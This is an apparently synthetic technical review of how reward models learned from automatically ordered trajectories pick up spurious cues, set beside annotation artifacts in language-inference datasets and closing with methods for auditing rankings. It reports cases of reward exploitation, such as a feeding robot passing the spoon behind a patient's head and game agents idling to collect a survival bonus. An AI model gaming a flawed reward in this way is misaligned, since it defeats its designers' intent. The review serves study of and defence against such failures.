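# Spurious Cues in Reward Models Trained on Automatically Ordered Trajectories

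## How a reward is learned from automatically ordered trajectories

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns a task by trial and error, using a numerical reward that separates good attempts from bad ones. Many tasks, such as feeding a patient gently or answering helpfully, have no obvious formula for this reward. Researchers often instead fit a reward model, usually a neural network, to comparisons between attempts and then use it to score new ones. People often make these comparisons, but that is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to order attempts without a human judge. One rule adds random actions to a program's behaviour and ranks the attempt with more of them lower. Another ranks later frames of a video above earlier ones.

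These rules are easy to apply, but the order they produce also reflects features other than quality. Noisier attempts at a game may be shorter, and later video frames show a later time on any clock in view. A reward model can fit the ordering by using these features, and a system trained on that reward model will then produce more of them, whether or not it does the task better.

### Returns and the pairwise ranking loss

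A state is a description of the situation at one moment, such as the pixels on a game screen, the joint angles of a robot, or the text written so far. An action is what the program does next, and a policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Running a policy once produces a trajectory, the record of the states it passed through and the actions it took. A trajectory's return is the sum of the rewards along it. The true reward is the measure the designers care about. In games and simulators, researchers know the true reward, which is the game score or the distance covered. They hide it from the learner and use it afterwards to check the result.

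*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, an algorithm that learns a reward from ranked trajectories. Earlier methods typically fitted a reward under which the demonstrations seem close to optimal, so a poor demonstrator led to a poor policy. T-REX instead fits a reward that accounts for the ranking. If the better demonstrations have more of some feature, the fitted reward can keep rising with that feature beyond its level in the best demonstration, and a policy that maximises this reward can outperform the demonstrator.

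The network assigns a number r(s) to every state s. A trajectory's score R is the sum of those numbers over its states. For two trajectories A and B, the model's predicted probability that B is the better one is

P(B better than A) = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(B) − R(A)))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, published in 1952. The right-hand form shows that the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the recorded order, and training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss over all pairs.

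Suppose trajectories A and B have three states each. The network gives A's states rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, which sum to a score of 1.0, and B's states rewards of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0, which sum to 2.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that B is better is about 0.82. If the ordering rule ranked B higher, the loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. If it ranked A higher, the loss is about 1.70, and the next training step will raise the rewards of A's states and lower those of B's.

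The formula contains no measure of quality, so any function of the states can satisfy it if the sums come out in the right order. Summing also lets length affect the score directly. A network that outputs 0.1 for every state scores a 100-state trajectory five points above a 50-state one and predicts with 99% confidence that the longer one is better.

In most of their Atari experiments, Brown and colleagues prevented this by comparing snippets of equal length. They took 12 full games from a partly trained agent, ranked them by true return, and cut 6,000 pairs of snippets, each 50 to 100 observations long. They also required the snippet from the better game to start no earlier than the snippet from the worse one, and reported that this worked better than random cuts, probably because it favours rewards that rise as the game progresses. But this constraint also makes elapsed time a predictor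 of the label, along with anything on the screen that changes steadily during a game.

### D-REX: ranking by injected noise

T-REX still needs someone or something to supply the ranking. D-REX, the algorithm Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) introduced in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, generates the ranking automatically, as follows.

1. Clone the demonstrator. A network learns to reproduce the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. The experiments used one demonstration of 1,000 steps for each simulated robot and ten demonstrations for each Atari game.
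2. Add noise. At every step the program takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise follows the clone. For Atari, ε took the values 0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, with 20 rollouts (complete runs of the policy) at each level. For the robots there were 20 evenly spaced levels with five rollouts each.
3. Label the pairs. Of two rollouts with different ε, the less noisy one counts as better. For the robots, the researchers discarded pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3.
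4. Fit a reward to the labelled pairs with the T-REX loss.
5. Train a new policy on that reward by ordinary reinforcement learning.

The final policies beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks.

The paper's intuition for why this works is that features common in noisy rollouts are probably bad, features common in clean rollouts are probably good, and features equally common at every noise level probably don't matter. Ignoring features that don't vary with noise is sensible, but a feature that does vary may still have nothing to do with the true reward. Jerky motion is a likely example, because random actions produce it whether or not it hurts performance.

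The labels rest on the assumption that more noise means worse performance, which Brown and colleagues supported with a derivation and with measurements. Suppose the clone picks the best action in a share β of states. Over T steps, the expected number of wrong actions at noise level ε is then roughly T(1 − β(1 − ε)). With T = 1,000 and β = 0.7, that is 300 wrong actions without noise, 650 at ε = 0.5 and 1,000 at ε = 1. The derivation assumes one best action per state, a constant β, and many available actions. It also assumes that the visited states are independent, which successive states of a game are not. It counts wrong actions rather than lost reward, although one mistake at a critical moment can lose more reward than a hundred elsewhere. A further result covers errors that compound over time, but it only limits how far the noisy policy can fall behind the expert. This limit loosens as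 noise rises, which allows performance to drop but does not guarantee that it will.

The measurements are stronger evidence. On two simulated robots and seven Atari games, average return fell almost steadily as noise increased, until it reached the level of random play. But these are averages over 5 or 20 rollouts, while D-REX labels individual pairs, and a lucky noisy run can beat an unlucky clean one. The trend also had an exception at the low end, because a clone with no noise tended to get stuck in most of the Atari games. In Breakout, it might never launch a new ball after losing one, and a few random actions got the game moving again. The Atari noise levels therefore start at 0.02 instead of zero.

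### The objection to how D-REX maps noise to performance

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, accepted that noise degrades performance but objected that the ranking loss ignores how much it does so. For three trajectories with rising noise levels and scores r₁, r₂ and r₃, if the outer two scores are fixed, the loss is smallest when r₂ = (r₁ + r₃)/2. This is because the loss rewards scoring the middle trajectory below the cleaner one and above the noisier one, and treats the two gaps alike. So noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100% yield the same middle score as levels of 0%, 50% and 100%, although a policy with 1% noise should perform almost as well as one with none.

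Chen and colleagues measured how performance falls as noise increases by injecting noise into trained policies on five Atari games and five simulated control tasks. An S-shaped curve, with its position and steepness fitted to each task, matched the fall with an average R² of 0.996 (1 is a perfect fit), compared with 0.812 for the relationship that D-REX assumes. Their method, SSRR, first learns a rough reward and policy from the demonstrations. It then injects noise into that policy and fits an S-curve to the resulting trajectories' returns under the rough reward. Finally, it trains a new reward so that each trajectory's total reward matches the curve at its noise level.

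The full SSRR pipeline's rewards correlated better with the true reward than D-REX's did, at 0.94 against 0.85 on HalfCheetah (a simulated running robot) and 0.97 against 0.62 on Ant (a four-legged one). On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the paper's introduction reports a correlation of 0.797 for D-REX, but its results section reports −0.023. The results table shows that 0.797 is for a variant of D-REX that adds noise to a policy learned by a different method, while −0.023 is for the standard version, which starts from a cloned policy. SSRR's own loss also failed on the cloned rollouts, at −0.050, so most of the trouble on Hopper came from the rollouts and not from the ranking loss.

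The midpoint theorem also applies a little less strongly in practice, because it assumes that each score can be set independently. A real network computes the scores from weights shared across many trajectories, so the midpoint is more a tendency than a guaranteed outcome.

The objection concerns the spacing of the scores. SSRR corrects that spacing but still trains on a target that depends only on the noise level, so a spurious feature that tracks noise without affecting quality predicts SSRR's target just as it predicts D-REX's labels. The problem should be worst along the flat parts of the S-curve, where two noise levels give nearly the same performance but D-REX still labels one rollout as better. In those pairs, the visible traces of the noise are likely to predict the label better than quality does.

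### Other ordering rules

Noise is one of several ways to order trajectories automatically. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) lists both noise and watching a learner improve, which means saving copies of an agent during its training (checkpoints) and ranking trajectories from later copies above those from earlier ones. When Brown and colleagues tried this second method with T-REX on simulated robots, the policies did about as well on most tasks as those trained on true rankings. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) keeps D-REX's noise ranking and also ranks every human demonstration above every rollout of the clone. Since those rollouts happen in a learned simulation, anything that distinguishes simulated states from recorded ones also predicts the label.

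For robot video, the usual rule ranks later frames of a successful demonstration above earlier ones. This assumes that achievement advances with time, as Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*. For text, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, ranked a larger language model's answer above a smaller one's, though they acknowledged that the smaller model sometimes does better. The remaining methods use a model as a judge. GPT-4o scored the candidate answers in the Tülu 3 training recipe, which Geng and colleagues set out to simplify, and some robotics methods ask a vision–language model which of two behaviours is better. A judge's verdict depends at least partly on the content of what it compares, whereas the other rules depend only on where a trajectory, frame or answer came from.

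### What makes a cue spurious

A causal diagram shows the problem with ordering trajectories by origin. The setting that the rule varies, such as the noise level, has three arrows leading from it. One goes to the quality of the behaviour, another to other features such as the length of the episode, the jerkiness of the motion and what the screen shows, and the third directly to the label.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, draw a different diagram for preferences that follow the true reward. In their diagram, some features of the behaviour determine the reward, and the reward determines the label, apart from noise in the judgments. Irrelevant features can still correlate with the relevant ones because of a common cause or the way the data was collected, but quality lies on the path to the label. Under an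 ordering rule, quality and the irrelevant features are both side effects of the setting that fixes the label, so the ranking loss does not distinguish between them.

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the ordering in the training data but should not affect the reward when quality is held fixed. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) likewise requires the learned reward to be invariant to features, such as response length, that have no causal effect on the true reward. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the task. For example, survival time is spurious in a game where a player can wait forever without scoring, but not in a game where the goal is to survive.

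Researchers also call this problem reward confusion, and *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) distinguishes it from goal misgeneralization. In the standard example of goal misgeneralization, a game character always finds its coin at the right-hand end of the level during training, and the trained agent still runs right when the coin is somewhere else. The reward there was correct throughout training and the policy generalised badly, whereas with a spurious cue the reward is already wrong before any policy training starts.

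### Three different faults

Sometimes the rule ranks the worse attempt higher, so the label is wrong. *PROF* (2025), a method for choosing between candidate reward functions, creates inferior trajectories by adding noise to expert ones, but leaves the last step unchanged because noise there can turn a success into a failure or a failure into a success. In language-model data, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, found that ranking by model size agreed with the reference answers on 85 to 89% of search-task pairs but only 66 to 67% of reasoning pairs, counting only pairs that the reference answers could separate. Training can tolerate some wrong labels. On Hopper, T-REX still performed reasonably well with up to about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. But Brown and colleagues made those errors by randomly swapping neighbours in the ranking, so they mostly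 affected trajectories of similar quality and favoured no particular feature. It is harder to learn from a rule that always errs in the same direction, for instance by preferring the longer of two equally good attempts, and the Hopper result is little guide to that case.

A reward model can learn a spurious cue even when every label is correct. *RRM* (2024) points out that if the winning answer is the longer one in 80% of comparisons, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting words or word fragments, without learning anything about quality. The same paper proves that ordinary reward-model training cannot always distinguish a feature that affects the preference from one that merely accompanies it. More data of the same kind may not help. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), two baseline methods improved only slightly as the number of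 comparisons grew, which the paper attributes to the extra samples reinforcing their reliance on spurious features. It helps to collect data in which the cue varies independently of quality. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) therefore recommends deliberately varying the underlying factors during data collection rather than gathering comparisons passively.

In the word-counting case, the fault is visible in the data because the model misorders the 20% of pairs in which the shorter answer won. Other cues cause no errors on the recorded pairs and become harmful only when a policy optimises the reward. Tien and colleagues describe a simulated robot that feeds a patient with a spoon. The reward should depend on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the learned reward often used the signed difference, which keeps falling as the spoon passes the mouth and moves behind the head. Almost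 every recorded trajectory approached from the front, where the two measures agree, so the labels were right and the reward model ordered held-out pairs well. A policy trained on that reward could earn more by carrying the spoon past the patient's face. D-REX had a milder version of this problem in Atari. Brown and colleagues found that the learned reward often gave a small bonus for staying alive, and some policies stayed at the start screen collecting it. To discourage this, they added recordings of an agent doing nothing and ranked them below everything else.

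Optimising for a small difference between training answers can push a model far outside the range of its training data. Geng and colleagues showed this with a deliberately chosen cue, the number of bold section headings in an answer. They started with a language model that averaged 5.9 headings per answer and trained it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two. No training answer had more than three, but the trained model averaged 81.1. Training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left the average almost unchanged, at 6.1. Their method adjusts the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, but the lesson also applies when a reward model is used.

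How much a cue matters therefore depends on what the reward model is for. Liang and colleagues argue that, for robots, choosing the best of a few candidates only requires ranking those candidates correctly, while training a policy on the reward is a search for high scores that can exploit any error in the reward. A reward model that has learned the signed difference could be adequate for sorting recordings in which every spoon comes from the front.

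## How annotation artifacts were found in language inference datasets

A spurious cue found throughout the recorded data is also in the held-out examples, so held-out accuracy does not reveal it. Around 2018, researchers studying language understanding ran into this problem in their inference datasets and worked out several ways to expose such cues. In natural language inference, a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (makes it true), contradicts it, or leaves it open (labeled "neutral").

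### Hypotheses written to order

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a collection of 570,152 sentence pairs. About 2,500 paid online workers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker received a photo caption, without the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave sample answers saying that there are animals outdoors (true), some puppies are running to catch a stick (possible), and the pets are sitting on a couch (false).

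The labels were mostly right. Four more workers labelled each of about 57,000 pairs, and the majority label matched the writer's intended label in 91% of them. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) used much the same procedure for MultiNLI. The premises of its 433,000 pairs come from ten kinds of text, including fiction, government reports and telephone calls. The training data and the "matched" test set use the same five kinds, and the "mismatched" test set uses the other five.

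In both collections, workers knew the label before writing the hypothesis, so the label influenced their choice of words as well as how the hypothesis related to the premise. Similarly, a noise level influences both the quality of a trajectory and its visible traces.

### The hypothesis-only baseline

The first test measures the accuracy of a new classifier trained and evaluated on the hypotheses alone, with every premise removed. The task makes no sense without a premise, so a classifier that beats the majority baseline (always answering with the most common label) must be using information in the hypothesis. A model that receives only part of each example is called a partial-input baseline.

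In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) ran this test with fastText, a simple classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, against 34.3% for the majority baseline. On MultiNLI it reached 53.9% on the matched set and 52.3% on the mismatched set, against about 35% for the majority baseline. Two other kinds of classifier gave similar results. In *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, Tsuchiya (2018) independently found the same weakness in SNLI.

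To find out which words were responsible, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ].

This is zero if the word is equally common under every label, and positive if it appears with one label more often than expected by chance. They added 100 to every count to keep rare words from topping the list.

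The words fit the shortcuts a hurried writer might take. Entailed hypotheses often used vague quantities such as "at least" and general terms such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors" in place of a specific dog, guitar or beach. Neutral hypotheses added details that the premise left open, with words such as "tall", "sad", "first" and "favorite", or gave a reason with "because". Contradictions often used "nobody" and "no", or described someone as "sleeping", which is incompatible with almost any activity. Cats were also common in contradictions, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. The instructions may have started some of these habits, since their sample answers contain "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause ("to catch a stick"), all of which became markers of the same labels in the data.

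The length of a hypothesis also helped predict its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer. About half of all hypotheses with twelve or more were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments. Some workers seem to have produced entailments by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed pairs, every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other pairs.

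No single word explains much of the 67%, because even the most predictive words are uncommon. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) found in *HypoNLI* that 99.7% of SNLI training hypotheses containing "Nobody" were contradictions, but few hypotheses contain the word. The classifier gets its accuracy by combining many such associations.

### The hard subset

The hypothesis-only result concerns the dataset and does not show whether models that receive both sentences use the same shortcuts. To test this, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into an easy subset, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and a hard subset of the examples it got wrong. They then trained three of the best models of the time on the complete training data and scored them on each subset.

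| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI matched, all | MultiNLI matched, easy | MultiNLI matched, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

All three models scored more than 20 points lower on the hard subset than on the easy one. The easy examples make up two-thirds of the SNLI test set, so they account for about 62 of DAM's 84.7 points. But the hypothesis-only classifier gets every hard example wrong by construction, so the models must have used the premise to get around 70% of them right.

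The size of the gap is harder to interpret. A model that relies on wording would do worse on the hard subset, but so would a model that reasons properly if those examples involved subtler inferences. The hard subset can also have its own artifacts. If a filter removes every contradiction containing "no", the remaining examples with that word are all neutral or entailed, so the word becomes a cue for those labels.

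Liu and colleagues used a stricter definition of easy and hard examples. They collected short word patterns, allowing gaps, that appeared with one label in more than 80% of the SNLI training examples containing them. An example is hard if every such pattern in it points to a wrong label, and easy if every pattern points to the right one. InferSent, an older model, scored 97.2% on the easy examples and 58.9% on the hard ones. RoBERTa, a stronger model pretrained on large amounts of text, scored 98.9% and 75.8%. Better models narrowed the gap, but RoBERTa's was still 23 points.

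### Ten datasets compared

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) applied the hypothesis-only test to ten datasets and beat the majority baseline on six. The gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets in which people wrote hypotheses for a given label. Accuracy was 69.0% on SNLI, against a baseline of 34.3%, and 55.5% on MultiNLI's matched development set, against 35.5%.

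In five other datasets, people only judged existing pairs. The hypothesis-only model had no advantage on three of these, and an advantage of five to seven points on the test sets of the other two. This suggests that writing hypotheses to fit a given label introduces more artifacts than labelling existing pairs. However, the datasets also differ in size, subject and number of labels, and Poliak and colleagues saw no clear trend by method of construction.

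The remaining three datasets were converted automatically from older material, and two of them contained usable cues. One of these, FN+, tests paraphrase by swapping a word in a sentence for another. A bad swap often broke the grammar, as in "That is the way the system creations", and bad swaps carried the label "not entailed". Poliak and colleagues checked 200 of the hypotheses by hand. Of those the model correctly classified as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly classified as not entailed. The model could do well by detecting bad grammar, a cue introduced by the automatic procedure rather than by hurried workers.

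The other case shows that a high hypothesis-only score need not come from an artifact. In SPR, hypotheses assert properties of things mentioned in the premise, for instance that some experts, or a campaign, were sentient. The hypothesis-only model reached 86.6%, above the best published result for models given both sentences (80.6%). But a model can answer correctly without the premise if it has learned true facts about the world, such as that experts are sentient and campaigns are not.

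### HANS: examples on which a shortcut fails

A hypothesis-only classifier cannot detect a cue that lies in the relation between the two sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, examined one such cue, the overlap in wording between premise and hypothesis. They named three shortcuts that a model might learn:

- Lexical overlap: the premise entails any hypothesis built from its words. This wrongly takes "The doctor was paid by the actor" to entail "The doctor paid the actor".
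- Subsequence: the premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This wrongly takes "The doctor near the actor danced" to entail "The actor danced".
- Constituent: the premise entails any complete grammatical phrase within it. This wrongly takes "If the artist slept, the actor ran" to entail "The artist slept".

Each shortcut is a special case of the one before, and the training data favors learning them. In MultiNLI, 2,158 training pairs fit the lexical overlap shortcut and only 261 contradict it. About half of the 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle those pairs with a second shortcut based on negation and still keep the lexical overlap shortcut.

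McCoy and colleagues then built a test set, HANS, in which each shortcut gives the right answer half the time. For each shortcut, they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 examples from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so that a model could not succeed by rejecting implausible events, such as a book reading a student. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

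They tested four models trained on MultiNLI. The best, BERT, scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test set. On HANS, it scored 95 to 99% on examples where the answer was entailment. Where the answer was non-entailment, it scored 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequences and 16% for constituents. None of the other three models exceeded 11% on any of these. Scores this far below the 50% expected by chance show that the models were consistently giving the answer the shortcuts predict. BERT failed every example in which the subject and object were swapped, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

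The examples were not too hard for people. Three linguists who had not heard of the project averaged 97% accuracy. Online workers averaged 76%, lower than on MultiNLI. But they did about equally well on entailment (75%) and non-entailment (77%), so they were not following the shortcuts.

To separate the effects of training data and model design, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples from the HANS templates to the training set, enlarging it by about 8%. BERT then scored close to 100% on every part of HANS. The only model that clearly failed was one that ignores word order, which still got only 26% of the non-entailed overlap examples right. For the other models, the original training set had contained too little evidence against the shortcuts. The added examples could also create a new shortcut. When they included passive sentences only with the label non-entailment, BERT got every entailed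 passive sentence wrong.

### Contrast sets: small edits that change the answer

HANS uses sentences unlike those in real text to test for shortcuts that its designers had already guessed. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed starting from real test examples. An expert changes an example's correct label with small edits, leaving the rest, including any artifacts, in place. The original and its edited versions form a contrast set. A model that relies on the unchanged parts will give the same answer as before, which is now wrong.

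The experts work without consulting a model, so the edits do not target one model's weaknesses. This also distinguishes contrast sets from adversarial examples, which try to change a model's answer while the correct label stays the same. Contrast sets are sensitivity tests, which *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes from invariance tests. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should alter the answer, and an invariance test changes something that should make no difference.

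Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten datasets. None is a standard inference dataset, but NLVR2 is close, since the model must judge whether a sentence is true of two photographs. One sentence describes two dogs of similar colour and pose facing each other, and the edited versions describe cats instead of dogs, three dogs instead of two, or dogs of different colours. The researchers reported accuracy on the edited examples and also consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every example right, including the original.

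| Dataset and task | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2, sentences about photos | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb, film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM, for or against a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| BoolQ, yes/no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| DROP, reading with arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| UD English, sentence structure | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

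The models' scores fell on all ten datasets, by 5 to 26 points. The researchers also tested themselves on four of the datasets, with different people writing and answering the edits. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, so greater difficulty does not explain most of the drop in the models' scores.

One mistake fails a whole set, so consistency falls as sets grow, and a low figure needs a baseline for comparison. The UD English sets have two sentences each, an original and one edit. They test whether a parser can tell if a phrase belongs with a verb or a noun, as in "They demanded talks with local US commanders" and "They demanded talks with great urgency". If mistakes on the two sentences were unrelated, the parser would get both right in roughly 30% of the sets. It did so in only 17.3%, which suggests that it often chose the same attachment for both sentences and so got only one right.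 Gardner and colleagues concluded that the parser relied mostly on the words before the phrase rather than on the phrase's content.

Experts spent one to three minutes per edit on most datasets, or about 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples, but about 15 minutes per edit on the sentence structure dataset. A model that fails on a contrast set has not learned the distinction in question, but passing is only weak evidence that it has, because the experts cannot try every possible edit.

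### What a partial-input baseline leaves open

Failure of a partial-input baseline is similarly weak evidence that a dataset is clean. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this with an artificial version of SNLI. They put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, and the combination gave away the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
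|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E in premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word occurs with all three labels, so the code word in one sentence gives no information about the label by itself. A model given both sentences can look up the label from the pair of code words and score 100% without understanding either sentence.

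Feng and colleagues found a weaker version of the same problem in the real SNLI. A hypothesis-only classifier based on BERT reached 70.1% accuracy. When they also gave it the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%, and it solved 15% of the examples that had counted as hard. In one of these, the hypothesis says that a boy is crying and the added noun is "camera". A person would not see a contradiction, but the training captions contain many children smiling at cameras, paired with hypotheses in which they cry. A test that uses only the hypothesis would miss this cue, and Feng and colleagues point out that ruling out one kind of artifact does not show that a dataset has none.

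Even when a hypothesis-only baseline succeeds, a model that also sees the premise may not be using the same shortcut. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, selected examples that a hypothesis-only or word-counting model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premise so that the right label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. Any cue in the hypothesis now pointed to the old label. On 300 rewritten SNLI examples, RoBERTa was right 73% of the time on average, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. A word-counting model was right on 16% of the rewritten examples.

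So RoBERTa was using the premise in most cases, but the paper's title overstates this a little. The paper describes accuracy on the edited examples as consistently above 70%, yet its results table gives 42% for those that changed from neutral to entailment. The drop from 91% could also mean that the model relied partly on the hypothesis. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies similar reasoning to records of AI agents' work. It uses partial-input baselines to find cues to where an agent went wrong, then moves a cue within a record while leaving the error in place, so any change in a judge's answer must be due to the cue.

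### Is every single-word correlation an artifact?

These tests require someone to tell an artifact from a legitimate clue. To avoid judging case by case, *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposed treating any correlation between the label and a single simple feature, such as a word, as spurious in language understanding tasks. Film reviews containing "amazing" are usually positive, but the word can follow "not" or be sarcastic. Meaning comes from how words combine, so in a dataset that tests understanding, no word should predict the label by itself. For two labels, this requires p(label | word) = 0.5 for every word.

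Real data will not meet this standard if its writers have any habits at all. Suppose that a writer thinks up examples without bias, but discards a proportion r of the negative ones that contain "amazing". For every positive example with the word, 1 − r negative ones survive, so the positive share is

p(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

With r = 0 this is one half, with r = 0.5 it is two-thirds, and with r = 1 it is 1. Collecting more examples from the same writer does not change the share, but it does make the bias easier to detect, and easier for a model to learn. The standard test statistic is

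z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p̂ is the observed share, p₀ the share expected without bias, and n the number of times the word occurs. A word that is positive 52% of the time has z = 0.4 after 100 occurrences and z = 4 after 10,000.

Gardner and colleagues computed z for all 28,000 words in SNLI and found far more biased words than earlier work had listed. Many were common words slightly associated with one label, including "for" and "to" with neutral and "there" with entailment. To test whether a trained model had learned these associations, they gave it single-word inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for that label was higher on the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. Single-word inputs are very unnatural, as the researchers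 acknowledge, so the effect within real sentences may differ.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replied that this rule treats two kinds of correlation as the same. His example is a set of short reviews made of a food, a linking verb and an adjective, such as "the pizza was delicious". Suppose that pizza gets mostly good reviews and sushi mostly bad ones, and that a number α between −1 and 1 sets the strength of this pattern. The share of pizza reviews that are positive is then (1 + α)/2, or 80% when α = 0.6. Both "pizza" and "delicious" predict a positive label, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes the sentiment of a review, while replacing "delicious" with "disappointing" does. The correlation for "pizza" depends on who wrote the reviews and could reverse in other data, whereas the one for "delicious" would fail only if the word changed its meaning.

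The rule also goes wrong in the other direction, because a word that doesn't predict the label by itself can still affect it. If half of all positive reviews and half of all negative ones contain a negation, then neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts the label by itself, although changing either one reverses the meaning of the sentence. This exact balance is so unlikely that almost every word in a real dataset will fail the rule. Eisenstein concludes that the correlations worth removing are those where the feature predicts the label but changing the feature would not change the label, and that recognising them takes knowledge of the task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) agrees that the label really does depend on some features commonly called spurious, and adds that a model should not be made invariant to those.

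The disagreement is partly about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that the word "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants to sort film reviews accurately, but they object to treating it as evidence that a machine understands language. Reward learning is closer to Eisenstein's case. In a noise ranking, a simulated robot's jerky motion predicts the order, and its speed may too. A rule against all single-feature correlations would reject both, even though speed may be what the designers want to reward.

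## Testing a trajectory ranking and its reward model for spurious cues

An auditor of a ranking therefore starts by judging which features of a trajectory should affect the reward in the task. Given a list of suspected cues, the auditor can apply four of the tests from language inference to ranked trajectories.

| Test | In language inference | For ranked trajectories | What it examines |
|---|---|---|---|
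| Cue-only ranker | A classifier that receives only the hypothesis | A ranker that receives only the suspected cue, such as length | The ranked data |
| Association table | How strongly each word goes with each label | How often the trajectory with more of a feature ranks higher | The ranked data |
| Hard subset | Accuracy on examples that the hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong | Accuracy on pairs that the cue-only ranker puts in the wrong order | The reward model, by the rule's own labels |
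| Contrast pairs | Small edits that change the correct answer | Matched trajectories that differ in quality or in the cue, but not both | The reward model |

### Testing the ranked data

A cue-only ranker receives the suspected cue for each of two trajectories and predicts which one the ordering rule ranked higher. If the cue is a single number such as length, the ranker can always pick the longer trajectory, or always the shorter one if that works better on the training pairs. For several cues at once, the auditor can fit a Bradley–Terry model with the cues as its only inputs. For video, the input can be a crop of the frame, such as the corner with the clock. Random guessing is right 50% of the time, so accuracy well above that on held-out pairs shows that the cue predicts the ranking.

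As in the hypothesis-only test, the ranker has to be a new model. Blanking out part of the input to an existing reward model would be a different test, and a poor one, because the model was never trained on such inputs.

Pairs of snippets from the same trajectories are not independent. T-REX's 6,000 pairs of Atari snippets came from 12 trajectories, which form only 66 different pairs of trajectories. If snippets of one trajectory appear in both the training and the test pairs, a flexible ranker can learn to recognise the trajectory instead of using the cue, so it is safer to hold out whole trajectories. A significance test that treats the 6,000 pairs as independent will also make weak associations look certain.

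The association table shows which features are responsible. For each candidate feature, it gives the share of pairs in which the trajectory with more of that feature ranks higher. For a noise ranking, the candidates might include length, changes of direction per second, idle time and the final number on the screen. Feng and colleagues point out that reading examples one at a time will not reveal such patterns, because they are visible only in aggregate.

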